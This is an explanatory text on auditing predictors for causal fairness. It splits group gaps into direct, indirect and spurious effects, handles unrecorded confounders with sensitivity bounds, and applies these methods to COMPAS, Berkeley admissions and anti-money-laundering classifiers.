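An unrecorded cause may also influence several confounders at once. In that case, Plečko and Bareinboim assign shares of the spurious effect to the background causes instead of the confounders, and give conditions under which those shares can still be determined from the data. They computed bootstrap intervals for the shares in the Broward County reoffending data, where age accounted for most of the spurious effect.

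### Effects on one person

The direct and indirect effects can also be computed for a single applicant, using the same three steps as any other counterfactual. For example, a non-member who attended a selective school and has a reference rating of 0.8 has a noise term of −0.2, since M = 2A + Z + noise. Her score is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. As a member she would have a rating of 2.8 and a score of 2.4, so her indirect effect is 1.0 and her direct effect is 0. She has no spurious effect, because that effect compares different people and her schooling is the same in both calculations.

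An average effect can hide differences between people. If the score were M × Z, she would gain two points by being a member and a non-member from an ordinary school would gain nothing, while the average gain over non-members would be 0.6.

Path-specific effects allow a narrower version of counterfactual fairness, which requires only that a person's prediction would be the same had A been different along the forbidden paths. In the example with an interview, suppose the employer forbids only A → M₂ → Ŷ. Changing A along that path raises any non-member's interview mark by 0.4 and score by 0.2, so the score violates even the narrower definition. Kusner and colleagues' original definition would count the full effect of 1.0, including the part that comes through references the employer considers honest.

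These individual figures depend more on the equations than the group averages do. If the effect of religion on references varied between people in ways the data didn't record, the average over non-members could still be 1.0 while the effect on this applicant was anything from zero to large.

### Age and other continuous attributes

All the effects so far compare two values of A, but age has many. An auditor who considers every age from 18 to 80 has 63 values and 1,953 pairs to compare, and may have to compare them along several paths. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, use derivatives instead. A derivative here is the rate at which the prediction changes as A increases slightly. By the chain rule of calculus, the rate along a directed path is the product of the rates along its arrows:

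rate along A → M → Ŷ = ∂M/∂A × ∂Ŷ/∂M

In a linear model the rates are the coefficients, so this calculation reduces to Wright's rule. Edström and colleagues simulate the outcome Y = −A + Z + M + noise, where M is A plus noise. The direct rate is −1 and the rate through M is 1, so the two cancel and A has no overall effect on Y, although both paths are active.

Edström and colleagues also simulate Y = A × Z × M + noise, in which the rates vary between people. The direct rate is Z × M and the rate through M is A × Z. For someone with A = 1, Z = 1 and M = 2, the rates are 2 and 1. For someone with the same A and M but Z = −1, they are −2 and −1. The two people's rates average to zero on both paths, so Edström and colleagues call a predictor fair along a path only if the rate is zero for every value of A and every setting of the background factors.

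They prove that if a predictor meets this condition on every directed path, its direct and indirect effects are zero between any two values of A. Finding no effect between a few pairs of ages doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a credit score rises steadily until age 45 and then falls at the same rate. The score is the same at 30 and 60, so comparing those ages shows no effect, but the derivative is positive at 30 and negative at 60.

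The derivative measure covers only directed paths. If older and younger applicants differ in ways that age does not cause, the auditor has to measure that part of the gap separately. The method also needs smooth equations, and Edström and colleagues recommend ordinary comparisons for attributes with a few categories, such as sex. The condition applies to every setting of the background factors, so checking it along a path through a mediator requires an equation for how age affects that mediator in each person. Records of different people at different ages cannot fully confirm that equation.

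## Allowing for confounders that were not recorded

To split the employer's gap between paths, we needed to know who had attended a selective school, Z. If the employer loses that record and scores applicants on references alone, then Ŷ = 0.5M and the gap is 1.2 points. Religion causes 1.0 of it, along A → M → Ŷ. The other 0.2 comes along A ← U → Z → M → Ŷ, because schooling still affects references (M = 2A + Z + noise).

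The formulas that assume a full record of the confounders now give a direct effect of 0, an indirect effect of 1.2 and a spurious effect of 0. Without Z in the data, they cannot represent the backdoor path, so they include its 0.2 points in the effect of religion. More data does not correct this, because it only narrows the bootstrap interval around 1.2.

This can change an auditor's verdict in either direction. If the employer must keep the effect of religion on scores below 1.1, the auditor fails a score that complies. If the employer has justified the effect of religion on references but not the paths from region, the auditor passes a score that still has 0.2 unjustified points. An attempted repair can also do harm. Taking 1.2 points off every member's score makes the group averages equal, but the new score is

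0.5M − 1.2A = −0.2A + 0.5Z + half the noise

so every applicant would now score 0.2 lower as a member than as a non-member.

The error can also hide part of an effect. If members had mostly grown up in the region with few selective schools, so that 30% of members and 70% of non-members had attended a selective school, the gap in scores would be 0.8. The auditor would report this gap as the frontdoor effect, although the true effect was still 1.0.

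### Where the hidden cause sits

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, separate three places where a hidden common cause can enter the Standard Fairness Model. It can link the protected attribute A to the recorded confounders Z, to the mediators M, or to the outcome Y. The damage depends on the place. For the split that starts from non-members, the usual formulas behave as follows:

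| Hidden cause links A to | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounders, Z | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Mediators, M | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Outcome, Y | Wrong | Correct only in special cases | Wrong |

A hidden common cause of A and Z is not a problem, because conditioning on Z blocks the path through it. Region was such a cause while the employer still recorded schooling.

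A hidden cause of A and M does not bias the estimate of the direct effect, because that effect uses the references non-members actually have. The indirect effect needs the references non-members would have had as members, and members' references are an unreliable estimate of these if the two groups differ in some unrecorded way. The parts must add up to the gap, so any amount the formulas wrongly add to the indirect part is subtracted from the spurious part, as happened when the employer lost Z.

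A hidden cause of A and Y distorts the comparison between members and non-members with the same references. Suppose managers used to do the hiring themselves and favoured the accent of one region. Members mostly come from that region, so the formulas would include this preference in the direct effect of religion. The estimate of the indirect effect is still correct if the accent adds the same amount to Y at every level of references.

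This third kind of cause matters for past decisions and outcomes, but not for a predictor whose inputs the auditor knows, because only those inputs affect Ŷ. An auditor who can run the predictor therefore needs to consider only hidden causes of A and M.

Schröder and colleagues also assume that no hidden cause affects both a mediator and the outcome. Aptitude is such a cause in the music degree, because it raises both test results. Among students with the same first result, the women finish two points above the men, so the formulas give a direct effect of −2 for being a man and an indirect effect of +2. Both effects are really zero, because sex has no effect on the final result. The assumption matters when Y is a real outcome, because aptitude, diligence and health often influence both a person's record and their later outcome.

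### Front-door adjustment

Pearl's front-door adjustment lets an auditor calculate the effect of A on Y exactly despite a hidden cause of both. It applies in the special case where a mediator M carries the whole effect and no hidden cause of A or Y also affects M directly.

*Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives the formula that then holds:

P(y | A set to a) = Σₘ P(m | a) × Σₐ′ P(y | a′, m) × P(a′)

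The first factor is the effect of A on M. The inner sum is the effect of M on Y, averaged over both groups so that the hidden cause has the same distribution as in the whole population.

Suppose that when managers did the hiring, good references went to 80% of members and 30% of non-members, and region had no influence on references. Managers hired 20% of applicants with poor references from one region. A good reference added 40 percentage points to an applicant's chance, and coming from the other region, where 90% of members and 10% of non-members grew up, added 30. The employer's records show these hiring rates:

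| | Members | Non-members | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reference | 87% | 63% | 75% |
| Poor reference | 47% | 23% | 35% |

Half of all applicants are members, so the last column weights the groups equally. The formula combines that column with the rates of good references:

- Everyone a member: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 35% = 67%
- Everyone a non-member: 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 35% = 47%

Managers hired 79% of members and 35% of non-members, a gap of 44 points. The effect of religion is 20 points, so the other 24 came from region, which nobody recorded.

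The conditions are hard to meet in studies of discrimination. References carry the whole effect only if no manager considered religion itself, and whether any did is often what an auditor wants to find out. If managers had also added 10 points for membership itself, the true effect would be 30 points, but the formula would still give 20. Hidden causes often affect the mediator too. Region, family wealth or neighbourhood can affect both the attribute and the record, as in the lost-schooling example, and diligent people may get better references and also impress managers in other ways.

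*Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) notes that these assumptions generally cannot be tested with data on A, M and Y alone, although an extra variable that is associated with A and does not directly affect Y can help. *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022) develops tests that use such a variable, partly because several researchers had doubted that the assumptions were plausible in practice. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains that the method also requires overlap, meaning that every level of M must include people from both groups, and describes it as virtually absent from the social sciences. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives weaker conditions under which the formula remains correct, but an auditor must still be able to defend them.

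For a predictor that uses only mediators, the formula reduces to each group's average score. The prediction is f(M) regardless of a person's group, so the inner sum is f(m). In the lost-schooling example, that gives 1.2 again.

### Limiting how strong the hidden cause can be

An auditor who cannot measure a hidden cause may still know something about its strength. For instance, the auditor may know that selective schooling adds one point to an applicant's references. Even if every member and no non-member had attended a selective school, schooling would explain only one point of the 2.4-point gap in references. Religion would then account for the other 1.4 points, and for 0.7 points of score. If instead every non-member and no member had attended one, religion would account for 1.7 points of score. The auditor can therefore rule out an effect of zero, but cannot tell whether the effect is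 1.0 or 1.2.

A sensitivity analysis estimates how much an unrecorded confounder could change an estimated effect. Statisticians trace the idea to Jerome Cornfield's work on whether something other than smoking could explain smokers' higher rates of lung cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) sorts the methods into two groups. Some give a range for the effect, assuming the confounder has a stated strength, and others calculate how strong the confounder must be to explain the effect away.

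Schröder and colleagues use a model of the former kind, which limits the link between A and the hidden cause U but places no limit on what U does to references. For an attribute with two values, the limit is

1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | z) ÷ odds(A = 1 | z, u) ≤ Γ

The number Γ (gamma), which is at least 1, is the largest factor by which learning a person's hidden characteristics could change the odds that they belong to the group, once we know their recorded confounders Z. Equivalently, among people with the same Z, no type of person is more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other. If Γ = 1, the groups do not differ in unrecorded ways and the usual formulas are correct.

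Suppose the employer has no record of schooling and awards one point for a good reference and none for a poor one. As before, 80% of members and 30% of non-members have good references, so the gap in average score is 0.5. To find the frontdoor part, the auditor needs to know how many non-members would have had good references if they had been members.

If Γ = 1, 80% of non-members would have had good references as members, the same share as among members. If Γ = 2, the types of people who get poor references as members could be anywhere from half to twice as common among non-members as among members. Since 20% of members have poor references, between 10% and 40% of non-members would have had poor references as members. Between 60% and 90% would have had good ones, so the frontdoor part is between 0.3 and 0.6.

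| Γ | Non-members who would have good references as members | Frontdoor part of the 0.5 gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 70–87% | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| 2 | 60–90% | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| 3.5 | 30–94% | 0 to 0.64 |
| No limit | 0–100% | −0.30 to 0.70 |

### Reducing nested counterfactuals to quantities with bounds

Sensitivity models limit the result of a single intervention on everyone, such as the rate of good references if all applicants were members. The direct, indirect and spurious effects are harder, because they concern one group and may use two values of A at once, as in Ŷ(a₁, M(a₀)). Schröder and colleagues therefore reduce each effect to simpler pieces:

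1. Write the effect as a sum over the possible values of Z and M. In each term, the outcome and the mediator have their own value of A, so no intervention sits inside another.
2. Replace each statement about one group with a statement about everyone. The average for everyone is a mixture of the two groups' averages, and one of those is already in the data.
3. Bound the remaining averages for everyone, using one limit, Γ_M, for hidden causes of A and M and another, Γ_Y, for hidden causes of A and Y.
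4. Combine the highest values to get the upper end of the interval and the lowest values to get the lower end. Where the effect subtracts a piece, swap them.

In the example with Γ = 2, the share of all applicants who would have good references as members is between 70% and 85%. Members make up half of the applicants, and 80% of them have good references. Removing them from the average leaves the non-members:

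(0.70 − 0.5 × 0.80) ÷ 0.5 = 0.60

(0.85 − 0.5 × 0.80) ÷ 0.5 = 0.90

These are the 60% and 90% in the table. For a predictor, step 3 needs only Γ_M, because the auditor can compute the prediction for any values of A, Z and M.

### Choosing Γ

An auditor can choose Γ by comparing the hidden cause with something measurable. If 70% of members and 30% of non-members in a survey attended selective schools, schooling corresponds to a Γ of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. If the auditor believes that no hidden cause is more strongly linked to religion than schooling is, they would put the frontdoor part between 0.23 and 0.61.

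The comparison depends on that belief. Region is more strongly linked with religion than schooling is. One region is home to 90% of members and 10% of non-members, which corresponds to a Γ of 9. If region affected references directly, for instance because employers in one place wrote kinder ones, the auditor should use a Γ of 9, and the interval would run from −0.21 to 0.68.

An auditor with no good comparison can instead raise Γ until the interval reaches zero, which happens at 3.5 in the example. Anyone who claims that religion has no effect on references must then assume that some hidden type of person is at least 3.5 times as common in one group as in the other. Experts can judge whether such a difference is likely.

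*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a legal-style threshold, counting an effect above 0.05 as a breach. It examines a system in which sex directly affects the outcome. Even at the strongest confounding tested, the lower end of the 95% interval falls only to about 0.21, so the finding of a breach stands. The result doesn't cover stronger confounding, so the choice of maximum needs justifying as much as the threshold does.

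A value of Γ from one sensitivity model does not apply to another. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes a family of models that measure the distance between groups in different ways. One model for continuous attributes compares probabilities rather than odds, which would give region a Γ of 5 instead of 9.

Γ also has no natural maximum, which makes it hard to say whether a given value is large. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) instead uses θ, the share of the population in which confounding can occur, which runs from 0 to 1. At θ = 0 the effect has a single value, and at θ = 1 the interval is as wide as it would be with no assumption. If θ = 0.2 in the references example, the frontdoor part lies between 0.18 and 0.70. A share of the population is easier to picture than an odds ratio,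 but it may be no easier for an auditor to estimate.

### Training a predictor against the worst case

Schröder and colleagues also use the bounds to train predictors. Their method minimises the prediction error while keeping both ends of the interval for each of the three effects within a chosen distance of zero. They compare it with a standard model, which has no fairness constraint, and a naive fair model, which limits the three effects but assumes no hidden causes. All three models take A as an input.

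They test the models on simulated data, with 20,000 people in each dataset and yes-or-no values for A, Z, M and Y. In one version, a hidden variable affects A and Y. At the second of four levels of confounding, the predictions had these bounds, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
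| Naive fair | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Both fair models do much better than the standard one on the indirect effect. The evidence that robust training beats naive training is weaker. The naive model's direct effect had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across runs, which is as large as its distance from zero. In principle, a hidden cause of A and Y should not distort naive training's estimates of effects on its own predictions, so some of the difference between the naive and robust models probably comes from how well each one trained. The hidden variable's variance is also only about 0.02 at every level, and raising the level mainly changes its average. A common cause creates an association only if it varies, so this is a milder test of confounding than the word "level" suggests.

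Robust training also reduces accuracy. On this version of the data, the standard model had an AUC of 0.82, the naive model 0.79 and the robust model 0.76. At the next level of confounding, the robust model's AUC fell to 0.52, close to random guessing, while the naive model's was 0.80. A model that gives everyone the same score has no direct, indirect or spurious effect, so the robust model is fair at that level partly because it learned very little.

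The real-data study uses the US Survey of Prison Inmates to predict sentence lengths for people imprisoned for drug offences, with race (white or non-white) as A and criminal history as the mediator. Schröder and colleagues treat the type of offence as the only legitimate reason for a longer sentence and relatives' imprisonment and citizenship as hidden causes. They train the robust model with Γ = 2. The standard model predicts much longer sentences for non-white prisoners than for white ones, while the robust model predicts similar lengths for both. Raising Γ from 1 to 4 increases the robust model's error only slightly.

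Nobody knows what sentences the prisoners in this study would have received if their race had been different, so similar predicted lengths show only that training met the constraint, not how much of the original gap was due to race. The survey also covers only people whom a court sent to prison, and the study limits sentences to one year. If courts imprison people of one race for lesser offences, the prisoners in the data already differ by race in ways that the recorded offence type may not capture.

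### Hidden causes among the other inputs

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, ask how unfair a predictor built to be counterfactually fair can be if its causal model omits hidden causes. They return to the law-school data and assume that race affects students' grades and entrance-exam scores, and that grades also affect exam scores. The predictor uses only the parts of the grades and exam scores that the model does not attribute to their causes.

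Their test then supposes that a hidden cause links the leftover parts, so that they have a correlation of p. It has four steps:

1. Refit the causal model to the same data with the correlation fixed at p.
2. Use the refitted model to generate each student's grades and exam score had their race been different.
3. Run the original predictor on the real and the generated records.
4. Average the squared difference between the two predictions.

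A squared difference of zero means the predictor is still counterfactually fair. The researchers repeat the steps for values of p up to a maximum that they call the confounding budget. With three or more inputs there are several correlations to set, so they use an optimiser to find the combination that gives the largest squared difference.

On the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, then stayed almost level between about 0.1 and 0.9. Positive correlations raised it more than negative ones. A second dataset, a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, gave a similar curve when the models predicted health from three kinds of job satisfaction, with race as A. In both cases the fair predictor had lower unfairness at every p than ordinary models did, whether or not they used race as an input. But the comparison is not like for like, because Kilbertus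 and colleagues measure the ordinary models' unfairness as their distance from the fair predictor's output, not by how each student's prediction would change if their race were different.

The test's design also explains why the damage was limited, since it allows hidden causes that link inputs to one another but not ones that link race to an input. In a purely linear model, hidden causes of the allowed kind would do no damage, because the difference between groups in each input would still equal the full effect of A on it, and the predictor would still remove the right amount. The test does not cover a hidden cause like region, which affects both religion and schooling. The employer's repaired score, 0.5M − 1.2A, would change by 0.2 if an applicant's religion changed, which is an unfairness of 0.04 on the squared scale.

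### Bounds without an assumed strength

All of these methods are forms of partial identification, in which an analyst finds every value of an effect that fits the data and the stated assumptions. The lowest and highest values are the ends of the interval. Assumptions about the strength of the unrecorded confounding or about the causal diagram can narrow it.

Rho and colleagues take their assumptions only from the diagram, in which an analyst states which variables may share hidden causes. Those causes can be of any strength. A hidden cause could take any number of values and act in any way, but the researchers prove that a limited number of values is enough to reproduce both the data and the effect of interest. For four yes-or-no variables that all share hidden causes, 17 values (2⁴ + 1) are enough. A sampling algorithm then draws thousands of models that fit the data, computes the effect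 in each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

In a simulation with 50,000 people, an algorithm that searched the data for possible diagrams could not rule out hidden causes linking A, Z and Y or A, M and Y. The intervals still contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. But a 95% range of sampled models is not a worst case, because it depends on which models are assumed likely before the data are examined and can leave out a model that fits the data perfectly well. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values for an approximate worst case.

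Without any limit on the hidden cause, an interval may be too wide to be useful. In the references example, the frontdoor part could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.70. The interval would include zero whatever the two groups' rates were, because nobody can observe the rate at which non-members would have had references as members, and that rate could equal their current one. Intervals that use only a diagram become informative when the diagram omits some two-headed arrows, but omitting them is a strong assumption. *Causal Humility* (2026) therefore distinguishes doubt about a hidden confounder, doubt about an arrow's direction, and disagreement about whether a path is legitimate.

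Faults in the data can widen intervals too, even for fairness measures that need no causal diagram. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) studies three such faults: labels that stand in for the outcome of interest, data that cover only part of the population, and other policies of the same organisation that affect the outcome, such as a lender's interest rates. Each of 14 standard fairness datasets had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three.

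For each fault, Fawkes and colleagues set a limit, such as the share of labels that may be wrong, and calculate the best and worst values of a fairness measure within it. They trained a predictor on Adult to satisfy equalised odds. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the worst-case violation was the largest possible. Statistical parity was less sensitive, as expected, because it ignores labels. Measures that compare outcome rates among people with the same prediction were the most sensitive. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with an analysis that makes few assumptions and then adding more, so that readers can see which assumption produces the conclusion.

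Some questions can only be answered with a range, even if the data contain every confounder. In the references example, suppose there are no hidden causes, so that 80% of non-members would have good references as members, up from 30%. The share of them who would be worse off as members could still be anywhere from 0 to 20%, depending on which people would have good references in each case. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, derive such ranges separately for direct and indirect paths, and note that even a randomised trial would not give exact figures. They also show that one path can offset the harm done by the other within the same person. In their example nobody is worse off overall, although the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path harms the other half.

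### When the interval cannot decide

An interval supports a verdict only if it lies entirely on one side of the auditor's threshold. If the rule for the references example allows a frontdoor effect of up to 0.1, the score breaks it at Γ = 2, where the interval is 0.30 to 0.60. At Γ = 3 the lower end falls to 0.10, and with any larger Γ the same records are consistent with both compliance and a serious breach. The auditor should then report that the evidence does not settle the question. The middle of the interval is not a best estimate, because nothing in the data makes it more likely than the ends. An interval that includes zero does not show that the score is fair.

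Data on more applicants would not narrow the interval much, because its width comes from the unrecorded variable. Recording that variable for a small sample can narrow it far more. The employer that lost its schooling records could ask 200 members and 200 non-members where they went to school. If 70% of the members and 30% of the non-members had gone to a selective school, the true difference would be between about 0.31 and 0.49, allowing for sampling error. Given that a selective school adds one point to references, the backdoor part of the 1.2-point gap would be between about 0.15 and 0.25, leaving a frontdoor effect of between 0.95 and 1.05.

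## Auditing real predictors

We can audit the imaginary employer's score exactly, because we wrote its formula and the equations behind its inputs. An auditor of a real predictor usually has only a table listing people, a few facts about each, and their scores, and has to supply the causal diagram. Researchers have done this many times with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and have reached very different results from the same records.

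### The COMPAS records

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Court staff fill in a long questionnaire about the defendant, which does not ask about race, and the software returns a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, matched them with two years of later records, and published the combined data. The file lists each person's race, sex, age, juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of current charge, and score, and whether they reoffended.

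ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score overrated the risk of 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it underrated the risk of 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. These error rates started a long dispute about the tool, but they do not show which paths produced the differences.

The file has several faults that affect any audit. It counts people as reoffending only if the police caught and charged them, so heavier policing of one group raises that group's recorded rate. It omits the questionnaire answers, so an auditor has only a few of the inputs. Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had reoffended, which raised the reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%.

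### The score and the outcome, path by path

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim compare white defendants with everyone else. They use the diagram described earlier, with age and sex in Z and the criminal record in M, to split both the gap in actual reoffending and the gap in the vendor's predictions. The figures below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals, and positive numbers mean a higher rate for non-white defendants.

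| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | Vendor's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 |
| Indirect, through the criminal record | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.5 |

The predicted gap is about twice the actual one, and most of the excess is in the direct part. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the predictions violate the doctrine of disparate treatment, but the data in the file are not enough to show this. The questionnaire does not ask about race, so the software probably has no arrow from race to the score. "Direct" here covers every route that avoids the recorded variables, including any effect of race on the questionnaire answers missing from the file. The same problem arose with the employer that did not tell its auditor about the references. The figures do support the narrower finding that,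 among people with the same recorded age, sex and criminal history, the predictions differed by race but reoffending did not.

Plečko and Bareinboim also imagine a court that accepts age and sex as grounds for a gap but rejects the criminal record. Under their rule, an accepted part must be as large in the predictions as in the outcome, and a rejected part must be zero. The spurious part passes, because 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2 (p = 0.30). The direct and indirect parts fail. If the court accepted the criminal record too, the indirect part would need to match the 5.1 points in the outcome. It is 7.7 points in the predictions, and the two intervals barely overlap, so the predictions would probably still fail.

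Most of the spurious part comes from age. Plecko and Bareinboim estimated in 2023 that the rate for white defendants was 2.6 points lower than it would be for all defendants if everyone's race were set to white. Age accounts for 2.2 of those points, about 85%, and sex for 0.4. The 2.6 is smaller than the 3.2 and 3.8 in the table because it compares white defendants with a population that includes them. About two-thirds of the people in the file are not white, so the difference from non-white defendants alone is 2.6 ÷ ⅔, or about 3.9 points. In the 2023 paper, Y could mean either the prediction or the later offence, but the three estimates are close enough that this makes little difference.

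### A diagram that makes the whole gap spurious

Rho and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about the same tool. They compare Black defendants with everyone else and count a score above 5 as high, which gives a gap of 25.4 points. They use an algorithm to search for diagrams that fit the data, rather than starting from a fixed diagram, and then settle whatever the algorithm leaves open. They allow no links among race, age and sex, no arrow from the criminal record back to race, and two-headed arrows wherever the data permit them.

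The resulting diagram has no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction and the spurious effect must account for the whole gap. Rho and colleagues put it between 23.5 and 27.7 points.

| Audit | Groups compared | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* | White and non-white | 6.0 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
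| Rho and colleagues | Black and all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |

Some of the difference comes from how the two audits group people. Hispanic defendants, for example, are in the higher-scoring group in the first audit and the lower-scoring group in the second. But the main cause is how the audits model the fact that Black defendants have longer criminal records on average. Plečko and Bareinboim draw an arrow from race to the record and assume that the two have no hidden common cause, so they count this association as an effect of race. Rho and colleagues attribute it to hidden common causes, so they count it as spurious.

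The choice of diagram determines whether COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness. It fails under the first diagram but passes with respect to race under the second, as Rho and colleagues point out. They still consider the gap unfair, because a tool that can infer where someone lives could use that information against Black defendants. They also describe the result as how much a person's chance of a high score would have risen had that person been Black, but in their own diagram, changing a defendant's race doesn't change anyone's score. The 25 points are a difference between groups that also differ in other ways.

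Neither diagram is easy to believe in full. The first implies that family wealth and neighbourhood link race with criminal records only through the effects of race. The second implies that race had no effect on anyone's arrests or charges, which is a strong conclusion to draw from six yes-or-no variables, with age split at 30 and prior offences at two. If the truth lies between them, race could cause anywhere from none to nearly four-fifths of the gap.

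The same method gives only wide ranges for age. Being under 30 rather than over 30 directly raised the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 percentage points, and the spurious part could be anywhere from −26 to 32 points. The diagram has no direct path from sex to the score. Rho and colleagues connect this with an earlier criticism that COMPAS overrates the risk of women, who reoffend less often than men with similar records. If that is right, adding a direct path from sex would make the score fairer to women.

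### A direct effect that cannot be negative

Edström and colleagues train their own neural network to predict reoffending among the Black and white defendants in the file, rather than auditing the vendor's score. They measure how quickly the network's output changes with each protected attribute. The direct rate, as a change in log-odds, is 0.32 for race (95% interval 0.19 to 0.50) and 0.35 for sex (0.23 to 0.49). Near a 50% risk, a change of 0.32 is about 8 percentage points.

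This need not contradict the direct effect of −0.1 points on actual reoffending in the first table, because Edström and colleagues average the absolute value of each person's rate, so effects that cancel between people still count. Random errors in a fitted network also push this average upwards. An auditor therefore needs a baseline, such as the value that the same network produces when the race column has been shuffled, before treating the average as evidence of a real effect.

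The two studies also treat the path through age differently. Plečko and Bareinboim treat age as a confounder and let their imaginary court accept it. Edström and colleagues treat age as a protected attribute, so they forbid its direct path to the prediction. They do not estimate how much of the racial gap comes through backdoor paths.

### Berkeley with a hidden cause

The Berkeley admissions data have a similar problem with the mediator, department. In 1973 the graduate school admitted 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants. (The 14-point gap in the earlier examples covers only the six largest departments.) Peter Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within departments in 1975 and found no pattern of discrimination against women. The statistician William Kruskal objected that something unrecorded, such as the applicant's state of residence, might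 affect both the choice of department and the decision. Department would then be a collider on the path sex → department ← residence → admission, and comparing applicants within a department would open that path.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, take up the objection. They allow a hidden cause of department and admission but none that involves sex. They then ask whether the records could have arisen without any arrow from sex to admission. If that arrow is missing, sex can influence admission only through the choice of department. Pearl proved in 1995 that the data must then satisfy an inequality for every department d:

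max P(d, admitted | sex) + max P(d, rejected | sex) ≤ 1

Each maximum is the larger of the figures for men and women. If every applicant chose the same department, and it admitted all the men and rejected all the women, the sum would be 2, so the arrow could not be missing.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the inequality on the six largest departments by drawing a million sets of probabilities that were plausible given the counts. None violated it. They also proved that any data of this shape that satisfy the inequality fit at least one model without the arrow. Because models with the arrow fit too, Bhadane and colleagues call the question of fairness "undecidable".

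Given the published counts, no set of decisions in these six departments could have failed this test, because applicants were spread too thinly across them. The largest sum is 0.32, in department C, which received 12% of the men's applications and 32% of the women's. Even if department C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44. The limit for every other department is below 0.37.

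The bounds on the direct effect of sex on admission are wide. Department A admitted 82% of the women and 62% of the men who applied. If there is no hidden cause, being a woman raised an applicant's chance of admission there by 20 percentage points. If a hidden cause can have any strength, the effect could be anywhere from −84 to 80 points. Bickel's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that any hidden cause is absent or weak. A sensitivity analysis with a stated limit on the hidden cause's strength would be more useful here than assuming there is none or allowing one of any strength.

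### Country and money laundering

Banks must look for transactions that may be laundering money, and official guidance encourages them to consider facts such as a customer's country of residence. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) audits three classifiers that flag suspicious transactions. Because real records are confidential, the audit uses a synthetic dataset of 5.1 million transactions, of which about one in a thousand is laundering.

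The protected attribute A is the country of the sending account. The mediator M is the account's activity, a measure that combines the number and value of its transactions. Multerer and colleagues accept the path through activity and object to the direct path. Their audit has four steps:

1. Train each classifier with and without country and activity.
2. Set every sender's country to the United States and use a separate model to predict what the account's activity would then have been.
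3. Run the classifier again and count the predictions that change.
4. Split the effect of each country, relative to the United States, into direct and indirect parts.

Two of the classifiers are graph neural networks, which learn from the network of accounts as well as from each transaction. Effects are relative to the rate at which the classifier flags US senders, so an effect of 0.5 means a flag rate 50% higher.

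| Classifier | F1 without and with country and activity | Predictions that change | Direct effect, range over 21 countries | Median indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.15% | −0.53 to 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GIN (graph network) | 0.20, 0.42 | 0.21% | −0.79 to 5.90 | −0.14 |
| PNA (graph network) | 0.56, 0.58 | 0.14% | −0.14 to 0.46 | −0.15 |

The share of predictions that change looks tiny, but so is the share of transactions that the classifiers flag. From its accuracy figures, GIN flags roughly 0.1% of transactions, so changing 0.21% of its predictions is a large effect. The direct effect of 5.90 belongs to a country whose simulated accounts laundered money at more than four times the usual rate. GIN flagged its senders almost seven times as often as US senders with the same activity. (The country names in the data are arbitrary.)

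GIN gained most from the new inputs and also depended most directly on country, which Multerer and colleagues see as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But PNA is the most accurate of the three classifiers, and country has small direct effects on its predictions. The evidence from these three suggests only that a model that relies heavily on country to improve its accuracy will also treat countries differently.

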